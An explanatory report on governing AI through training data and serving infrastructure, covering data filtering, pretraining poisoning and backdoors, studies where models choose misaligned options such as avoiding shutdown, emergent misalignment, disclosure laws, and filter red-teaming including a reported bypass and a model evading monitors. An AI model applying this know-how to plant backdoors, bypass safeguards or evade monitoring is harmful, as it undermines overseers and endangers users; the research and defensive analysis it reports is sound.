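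O'Brien and colleagues also found that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none explains in those statements precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. For most general-purpose models, outsiders have to take the developer's word that it filtered well, even when the weights are public.

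### How little bad data it takes

Filtering removes text in bulk, but planting a behaviour may take very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much it takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

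Poisoning means adding documents to the training data to make the model misbehave. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model here.

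| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack still worked even though the share of poisoned data fell by a factor of more than 20. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their proportion.

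This makes percentages a poor basis for a safety rule. If a regulator let 1 per cent of a 13-billion-parameter model's training text go unchecked, the unchecked text would be about 6,000 times larger than the attack. It also makes filtering difficult. A filter that catches 99 per cent of unwanted biology text works well, but a filter against poisoning has to catch most of a few hundred documents among many millions.

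Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as getting round safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The largest training set in the study was less than 4 per cent the size of Instella-MoE's. Souly and colleagues also planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, and its effect slowly faded when they continued training on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text varies with its size and with how far its training has progressed, so the "near-constant" result may hold only under some conditions.

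Researchers disagree on whether ordinary post-training removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over another in models, then trained them on clean conversations. Models of 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while those of 709 million and above kept less than 15 per cent. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a triggered harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean post-training more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. Both findings may be right, because unlearning a mild bias is different from unlearning a triggered behaviour, but developers can't tell from either study what to expect in models a hundred times larger.

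Anthropic argues that publishing such results helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the dataset and the finished model, and because getting text into the dataset was always harder than writing enough of it. But this defence requires inspecting the data, which usually only the developer can do. A customer who tests the model on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

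### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

Filtering training data has worked less well for removing tendencies than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into harmful answers. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

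In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models pick up tendencies from what people write about AI. The internet contains much fiction, journalism and research in which AI systems deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model acting as an AI assistant might imitate the systems described in that material.

The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The control started from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. For the second model, the team filtered out most text about AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

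Each model then faced 4,174 short scenarios with two options, one acceptable and one that would serve a misaligned system's interests, such as avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues drew some of the scenarios from articles and the rest from textbooks. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training:

| Training data | Article-based scenarios | Textbook-based scenarios |
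|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The team wrote thousands of synthetic documents to match each article-based scenario, so the first column partly measures how well the models learned material written for the test. No documents matched the textbook-based scenarios. Good examples still improved the models' behavior in those scenarios, but bad examples didn't make it worse, so the claim that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse depends mainly on results from the filtered model. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

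Much of the difference remained after the models went through identical post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time and the control 34 per cent. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the control. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

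A developer could add the good examples without retraining a model from scratch. Adding them only in the final 1 per cent of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they ran throughout. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that commercial developers now use. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models of up to 110 billion parameters and got more discouraging results.

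Researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either to follow a charter of rules or to make the most money. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice of ship. In later cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, so the documents had shaped how it interpreted the ambiguous examples.

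The team then changed 164 (2 per cent) of those fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules accurately and endorsed the rules about as often as before, so an evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change.

Describing good conduct also worked less well than demonstrating it. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, earlier training on the charter raised the 110-billion-parameter model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain was smaller when the documents used in that earlier training described those two rules instead of demonstrating them.

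These results can be reconciled. The post-training data used by Tice and colleagues dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content and contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it did not contradict what the model had read earlier. Baines and colleagues deliberately introduced a contradiction. Early text seems to set a default that persists where later training does not address a topic and is overridden where later training contradicts it.

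This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, since anybody can do the later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens of specialist text failed to restore the missing biology, whereas here 164 examples were enough to override the charter. The comparison is rough because the experiments measure different things, but it suggests that a developer can keep knowledge out of a model it releases much more reliably than it can make the model's good values last.

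### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of late training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

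The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not show the broader change. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and in much smaller models.

Tice and colleagues cite further work that produced emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. They also found that good examples in pretraining didn't protect a model against it. A filter for dangerous subjects wouldn't have protected Betley's model either, because flawed code is common and isn't a dangerous subject in itself.

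Training data can sometimes pass on a trait even when it contains nothing visible to filter. In a 2025 experiment on what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a "teacher" model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

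The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or very similar base models, which limits the danger. A developer who distils from an unrelated company's model is probably at little risk. But developers often use one version of a model to write training data for the next, and those versions can be similar enough for the effect to occur. An inspector who read every line of such data might find nothing wrong with it, so a useful audit would also need to record which model wrote the data.

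### Facts and skills

Filtering works best when the unwanted knowledge is factual and belongs to a recognisable field that the developer can do without. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way. Removing text on whole areas of science or engineering has produced lasting gaps, but attempts to remove toxicity, or niche topics within a science, have not. The failure on niche topics is a problem for governments, which would usually want to remove a few dangerous procedures and keep the rest of virology.

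Filtering out one field can also weaken a related one. Rathi and Radford's token filter was aimed at medicine but slightly reduced their models' ability in biology. The filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions in general, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have taught them to answer questions about one and refuse the other. Removing most of the text on a subject also doesn't always remove the ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

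General skills are even harder to filter out. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering because the harmful capability is so closely tied to the useful one. Finding a memory error, whether to fix it or exploit it, depends on skill at reading code. A developer could remove exploit write-ups from the training text, but the model would still learn programming from the rest and could read a write-up if a user supplied one. It may also learn part of the skill during reinforcement learning, when it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and filtering documents would not prevent that.

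Casper and colleagues raise the wider possibility that a model could develop unsafe capabilities from training data in which every document is harmless. If harmless code gives a model unsafe capabilities, the developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at coding, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

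## Whether training data can be regulated

Leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training text gives lasting protection, but the developer has to choose to do it, and the protection ends when somebody supplies the missing text. To use training data as a control point, a government would have to require developers to leave the text out, check that they did, and keep it away from people who want to put it back.

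### Why most text is out of reach

Sastry and colleagues rated data low on detectability, excludability and concentration of supply. A virology paper, for example, may be on a journal's website, in university archives and in several years of web crawls. Developers can train on it without an outsider noticing, and the copies remain if the journal withdraws it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that governments should make more use of data in governing AI, but concedes that data is easy to copy, often hard to keep from people and increasingly easy to synthesise.

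*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) describes the public web as a shared resource that Wikipedia editors, Reddit commenters, open-source programmers and archivists built together. None of these people can withhold it from AI training on behalf of the rest.

Regulators can count the tokens in a training dataset, but the count is a poor guide to danger because a small amount of text can be harmful. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a useful laboratory protocol might fill a few pages. Removing harmful data after a dataset's release is only a partial remedy. After David Thiel found images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset, its publisher withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. That helped with future training but did not change the models already trained on the original.

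A developer that can't get the text it wants can also have a model write it, as the K2-Horizon team did. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that this may weaken rules on both data and compute. Withholding a textbook from a developer does little if a model trained on it can produce a passable substitute.

### Data that few people hold

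Some data is much easier to control because a model can't generate the results of an experiment that nobody has done. For example, learning which mutations help a virus spread requires making the variants and measuring them. Few laboratories can do this safely, and they are the only source of the data until they publish it.

Licensed archives also have an identifiable owner, who can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. But most of these archives are valuable for their good writing, so controlling them matters more for copyright than for safety. An archive of unpublished technical reports would be an exception.

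Developers pay programmers, doctors and scientists, often through specialist firms, to write problems, answers and scoring rules for post-training. These tasks are scarce because they are expensive. A regulator could approach the specialist firms much more easily than millions of website owners. Models also learn skills from the tasks that developers struggle to remove by filtering documents. But once a developer sells access to a model trained on the tasks, rivals can try to copy its skills by distillation without buying the tasks themselves.

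User records, such as chat histories and uploaded photographs, usually stay with the company that collected them, and privacy law already covers many of them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Such an order works as long as the company holds the only copies of the models.

### Access levels for biological data

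Of these four kinds of data, pathogen data has the clearest connection to catastrophic misuse. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, James Black and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments sort new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. More than 100 researchers supported the call for controls.

Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. The higher levels would cover data that connects a pathogen's genetic sequence to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Access conditions would become stricter with each level, from identity checks to a requirement to work inside a secure computing environment. Researchers can analyse the data or train a model on it there without taking a copy away.

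The proposal does well on the tests that most data fails, because few laboratories produce such measurements and a secure environment can exclude people. It can do much less about data that is already public. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but Black and colleagues had earlier restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. Anyone can download viral genomes, so access levels would mainly protect the data that future experiments produce.

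Controls on training data would also hinder legitimate work. A vaccine researcher at a small university may find it harder to get approval than a colleague at a famous one. Someone would also have to classify each dataset before its danger is fully clear. Countries outside the scheme could still publish similar measurements.

### Small models with the right data

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue for giving data a much larger role. Lawmakers often identify powerful models using thresholds for parameter count or training computation. Gupta and colleagues think these thresholds are a poor measure of risk, because a small model with suitable data can match a large one. Conversely, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might, they note, never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

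Their main demonstration concerns image segmentation, in which a model marks out the objects in a picture. They compared published results on RefCOCO, a standard test scored by how closely the area a model marks matches the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. UniLSeg scored 81.7 with 170 million parameters, while Google's PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion, about 18 times as many.

That comparison shows that size isn't decisive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data, because one model is a segmentation specialist and the other a general model for images and text, so their designs and training methods also differ. Gupta and colleagues cite a language example that is closer to their point. After researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied documents, it overtook GPT-3.5, which had been well ahead.

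They also point to rising efficiency. In under a year, the best accuracy among a group of image classifiers rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent, while the computation needed to process one image fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. Legal thresholds count the computation used in training, so the example supports the general trend more than the specific complaint.

The argument holds for narrow tools. ESM3-open, a protein model, has only 1.4 billion parameters, yet its developers thought its viral data sensitive enough to remove. Good data also lets small general-purpose models catch up with older frontier models, and Epoch AI found that they did so within a year. The argument does not hold when general-purpose models of 2026 are compared with each other, because the developers of the largest models have good data too, and the best small models are still well behind them.

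Gupta and colleagues would rather apply existing laws on personal information, classified material and child abuse images to datasets. They also propose a test, which they were still developing, that separates fluency from correctness. A model needs enough parameters to produce a certain kind of output fluently, but once it has them, they expect better data to improve its answers more than extra size would. Developers could then reduce a worrying ability by shrinking the model or by removing particular data.

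Inspecting training data works best when the danger is a specific item, such as a person's social security number. It works less well for what Gupta and colleagues call derivation, where a model combines harmless sources into something new. In their example, a model derives how to build a toy rocket from an introductory physics textbook and a chemistry textbook, neither of which would fail an inspection. They also count documents supplied while the model is running as data, and inspecting the training set would not find those.

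### Duties along the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues survey 15 ways to govern frontier models through data and concentrate on five, aimed at different parts of the supply chain.

People who produce data would add canary tokens, which are strings of characters that appear nowhere else, to their documents. If a model can complete a document's string, its developer almost certainly trained it on that document or a copy. A careful developer can search for known canaries and leave out the documents that contain them, but an unscrupulous one can instead delete the strings and keep the text.

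Developers would have to filter malicious content out of both pretraining and post-training data, mostly automatically. An official could check this by reading the filter's rules and sampling the data that passed, or by testing whether the finished model has the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The test should include fine-tuning, because a model that only refuses to answer can look like one that never learned the subject.

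Developers and data vendors would also have to report on their datasets. A confidential report could contain far more detail than a public one, and officials could check developers' reports against vendors' reports. If a vendor reported selling a set of virology problems to a developer that didn't mention them, an official would know to ask about those problems.

The other two duties concern who gets the data. Companies would have to improve the security of their datasets and of the algorithms that generate synthetic data, and inspectors could test this security as they would test protection for weights. Vendors would have to run know-your-customer checks before selling sensitive data, and auditors could compare those records with invoices. These checks suit expert-written tasks and private archives, which developers have to buy from someone, but they can't stop a developer from collecting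 free text from the web.

### What developers already have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This includes developers of open-weight models, who get no exemption here. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they have to fill in, which covers every stage of training:

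| Subject | What a developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mixture |
| Free public datasets | The name of each one above 3% of all such data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Titles and owners |
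| Web pages it collected | Crawler names, dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | The marketed models that wrote it, and a description of any others | Amounts and examples |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it removed such content | Details of the filter |

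The size bands are so broad that Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining text fall into the same band as a dataset of just over 1 billion tokens. Small companies can list fewer domains, and a company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

A safety regulator could still learn something useful from the completed forms. If someone finds abuse images or poisoned text in a major public dataset, the forms show which developers named that dataset. They also record which models generated the synthetic data, which an auditor would probably want to know, given the subliminal learning experiments.

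But the regulator couldn't learn from the summary how much virology a model was trained on or whether the developer had tried to remove it. The Commission asks about removing content that is illegal under EU law, and a virology paper is legal. A set of hazardous documents can also be far smaller than 3 per cent of the public data. These gaps follow from the summary's purpose, which is mainly to help people exercise legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

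For months the largest companies didn't complete the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions with new models. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found none from those three companies or from Anthropic, Meta or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar, unlabelled document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

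They scored all five against 242 questions about clarity, completeness and ease of use. The Swiss model family Apertus got 93 per cent for transparency and Phi-4 got 33 per cent. Bria 3.2, whose developer said it used only licensed data, got 87 per cent, although the Commission asks for very little information about such data. A high score therefore shows that a developer completed the form well, but a reader may still know little about the contents.

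On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries by then, but on pages that the researchers had trouble finding. The group's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries, and it cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

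The Commission says the AI Office won't check work by work whether a developer used particular content. According to Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026), its first reported formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned security practices. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported before enforcement began that safety and security were likely to come first. Officials may learn more about dangerous capabilities from those requests than from the public summaries.

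California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the law seems to reach well beyond large developers, to companies that materially modify other people's models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to respond, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes their filings as broad and without detail on specific datasets. Goodwin expects other companies to base their filings on these two, so vague disclosures could become the norm.

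### Checking the declaration

Both laws depend on developers describing their data honestly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

An outsider can sometimes prove that a developer used a document to train a model. Gupta and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, including personal information about dozens of people. But models memorise only part of their training data, mostly unusual or repeated passages. A more general method, membership inference, tests whether a model predicts a document better than it would be expected to without having been trained on it. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such tests barely beat guessing on large language models in most settings. One difficulty is that a model may predict a document well because it was trained on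 a similar one.

A safety regulator usually has the harder task of confirming that a developer did *not* use certain data. Failing to extract a virology paper from a model doesn't prove that the paper was absent from the training data. Testing the model's knowledge of virology is more informative, but a developer could have trained the model to hide that knowledge. Tests would also miss a backdoor unless they included its trigger.

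A checker can do better if the developer cooperates. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method called proof of training data. The developer gives the checker its training code, its data in the order it was used and copies of the weights saved during training. The checker picks some intervals between saved copies, repeats that training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. The checker can also test whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data that supposedly came just before it, an effect that fades as training continues.

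Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training the model, so the checker has to repeat only a sample of intervals. If it repeats one interval in a hundred, it has a 99 per cent chance of missing an undeclared document that the developer used in only one interval. Even a repeated interval rarely matches the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and the checker could mistake the effect of a small addition for a rounding difference. The method is therefore better at catching a developer that conceals a large dataset than one that conceals a few hundred documents.

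It also requires the developer to show somebody its data, which companies treat as a trade secret. Inspectors could work on the developer's own machines to reduce the risk of a leak.

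## Serving infrastructure: accounts, filters, logs and withdrawal

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can still control who uses the model if everyone has to access it through the developer's servers. The developer can check who its users are, block some requests, limit each account's usage, keep records, fix a fault for everyone at once and switch the model off. In practice, nobody can force a person who has downloaded the weights to apply these controls.

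### Lending a model without handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. At the time, developers who worried about misuse mostly discussed how much of their research to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information.

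He thought that publishing part of a model worked badly, because no amount of published information allows only good uses. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People either couldn't get it to produce text or found replacement code online and had the whole chatbot.

Structured access means limiting who may use a model and for what, and preventing users from altering or copying it. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's service for GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI allowed some uses (extracting keywords), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts). It could enforce these rules because it saw users' requests and could block their accounts. It could also change the rules later.

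A rule about purpose can also be more precise than a filter on training data. To stop people using a model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medicine from the training text, but that would weaken the model for everybody. The developer could instead turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis.

Shevlane also looked at tools such as licence keys and encrypted weights for controlling copies that run on users' own machines. He called this an uphill struggle, because the user controls the hardware and the developer can't see what happens on it.

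### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra filters against misuse, and Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted.

The filters are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, or building frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it blocks a conversation in Anthropic's own apps, the software sends the request to an older, weaker model,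 Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Companies that build on Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason, unless they opt for the same fallback.

Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5 without safeguards. It reports no separate scores for Fable 5, because the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, the fallback |
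|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average share of exploit-building milestones reached on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that ended in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model could at least corrupt memory by writing to it | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced at the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is small on CyberGym, where the model only has to trigger a flaw that someone has described to it, and very large on Firefox, where it has to turn a crash into an exploit. The filters therefore mainly withhold the ability to build exploits. A flagged user may get less capability than the right-hand column shows, because Anthropic switched off Opus 4.8's safeguards for at least the ExploitBench comparison.

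The UK's AISI tested early versions of the unfiltered model. The model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, in six of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, though the simulated networks had no human defenders.

The difference in biology is harder to express as a score. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks the unfiltered model could significantly help a well-resourced group, so it launched Fable 5 with filters on most biology and chemistry.

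Outside these subjects the two products behave almost identically. When Anthropic sent both a broad set of harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos 5's replies didn't help with the harm in 97.1 per cent of cases, and Fable 5's didn't in 96.9 per cent. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app raised Fable 5's figure to 98.5 per cent, roughly halving its harmful replies. Anthropic also used that prompt to correct most of a decline in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and said it would work on the problem when training later models. A company that uses the API without the prompt doesn't get the correction.

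Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have Mythos 5, however good Fable 5's filters were. Anthropic concedes that a determined and highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks exploit creation. The most advanced features went first to a small group of testers, according to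 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on the model's own behaviour. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. The account system determines which setting applies, but the refusals themselves are trained into the weights, so someone who stole the weights could presumably choose the permissive setting.

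### What the filters stop

Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts (99.3 per cent) when nobody tried to evade them. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work, and the filters flagged attempts after 27 turns on average. If a filter has to detect a pattern before it flags an attempt, the model will have done some of the work by then.

Attackers do try to evade filters, so Anthropic gave outside testers a set of hacking tasks and asked them to get the model to complete them. Many of the tests used Opus 4.8 with nearly the same filters instead of Fable 5 itself:

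| Tester | Model tested | Effort | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of a longer attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
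| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one earlier method, and about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks |

The automated attacker completed 57 per cent of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7, so the new filters were a large improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as a single technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

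The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks much or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, while a real attacker could do both. AISI's result deserves more attention because its team made progress within hours and was still working when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautions that these were interim findings and that the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5's filters compare with other companies'.

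Anthropic expects the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and claims little more. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it aims to make a bypass slow and difficult enough that staff can notice and stop one before anybody uses it at scale. The filters therefore depend on logs and on staff who respond quickly.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers on top of the refusals, but because attackers can retry, a service has to watch accounts as well as single requests.

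A service can also monitor the model for actions that no user asked for. OpenAI added classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes get past such monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI hasn't seen this ability lead to worse behaviour overall, and in its tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

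### Fixing a fault for everyone

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's filters. The researchers had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the classifier succeeded against the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time. From 1 July, every request to Fable 5 went through this classifier.

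It's less clear how much harm the fix prevented. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore regards the bypass as minor. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though anyone with the original report and access to the other models could check it. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

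The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a bypass that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless work. A wider margin blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often.

Developers have no agreed way to say how serious a bypass is, which makes it hard for a government to know when to intervene. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first criterion.

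### Wrongful blocks and computing costs

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure isn't an error rate, because it combines attacks, legitimate security work that Anthropic meant to block, and mistakes. But most of the people affected were almost certainly harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filters trigger in 4 per cent of all sessions. Even if the filters catch every attacker, 399 of every 400 flagged sessions aren't malicious.

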